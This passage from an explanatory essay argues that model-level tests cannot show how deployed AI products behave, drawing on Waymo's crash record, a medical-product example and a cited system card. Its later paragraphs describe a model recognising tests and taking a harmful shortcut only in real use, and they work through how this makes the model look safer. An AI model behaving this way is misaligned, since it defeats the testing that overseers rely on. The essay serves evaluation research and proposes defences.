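Waymo also combines results from many software versions, because each version alone has too few miles. A fault in a new version can affect the whole fleet at once, whereas one human driver's bad habit affects one car. CBT News notes that Waymo has had several recent recalls and that federal regulators are looking into specific incidents, which is compatible with a very good average safety record. A company therefore needs other evidence before each release, such as simulations and tests of known hazards.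 The crash record then shows whether that evidence was reliable.

### When behaviour in tests differs from behaviour in use

Crash statistics come from ordinary trips, but most evidence on the safety of language models comes from tests of the model. Developers and customers then use the results to predict how a product built on the model will behave.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* that testing only the model can't establish alignment, meaning how well an AI system's behaviour fits what people want from it, in a deployed product. They write a product's behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is everything built around it, such as instructions, memory and tools, and C is the setting, including who uses it and who supervises. When S and C vary, a test of M alone can't determine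 B.

One example compares two medical products built on the same model. The first passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction to the model and returns its first answer. The second makes the model ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The second might catch a dangerous allergy that the first would miss, but a test of the model alone would give both products the same score.

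One experiment suggests that knowing a model well is not enough to predict how added instructions will affect it. Researchers gave three leading models four different sets of instructions and had people rate 180 conversations without knowing which set was in use. Instructions to help users check the answers brought one model to the top of the scale on that measure but had no effect on another. The researchers also examined 11 well-known benchmarks and found that none measured whether an answer helps the user verify it.

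Tests of the model are still useful. If a model gives a fatal dose when asked directly, a developer has good reason to worry about every product that uses it. A good score is weaker evidence than a bad one, because the product may put the model in situations that the test left out. Tests of the whole product have the same limit, because its users and setting can change afterwards.

Another problem arises if a model can tell a test from real use. OpenAI's system card (its safety report) for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), found that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested.

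A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model takes a harmful shortcut in 1% of real tasks, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of the tests, testers will see the shortcut in 0.2% of them. Running ten times as many tests would make this estimate more precise, but it would still be a fifth of the real rate. If the next version takes the shortcut just as often in real tasks but recognises 95% of the tests, the measured rate falls to 0.05% and the model looks four times safer.

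This also weakens one of Cohen and Hutter's replies, at least for models that have had further training. They argued that an imitator would have no reason to form beliefs about what happens outside its training. But language models learn from text that includes many descriptions of how developers train and test AI, so they could pick up such beliefs by imitation alone.

Testers can make their tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real tasks, and can compare a model's behaviour when it appears to recognise a test with its behaviour when it doesn't. Developers can also check samples of the model's work for actual customers, much as Waymo counts crashes on actual trips. Samples work well for frequent, minor faults. For a fault that occurs once in a million tasks, a developer would have to check about three million tasks for a 95% chance of finding one example, and would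 need some way of recognising it.
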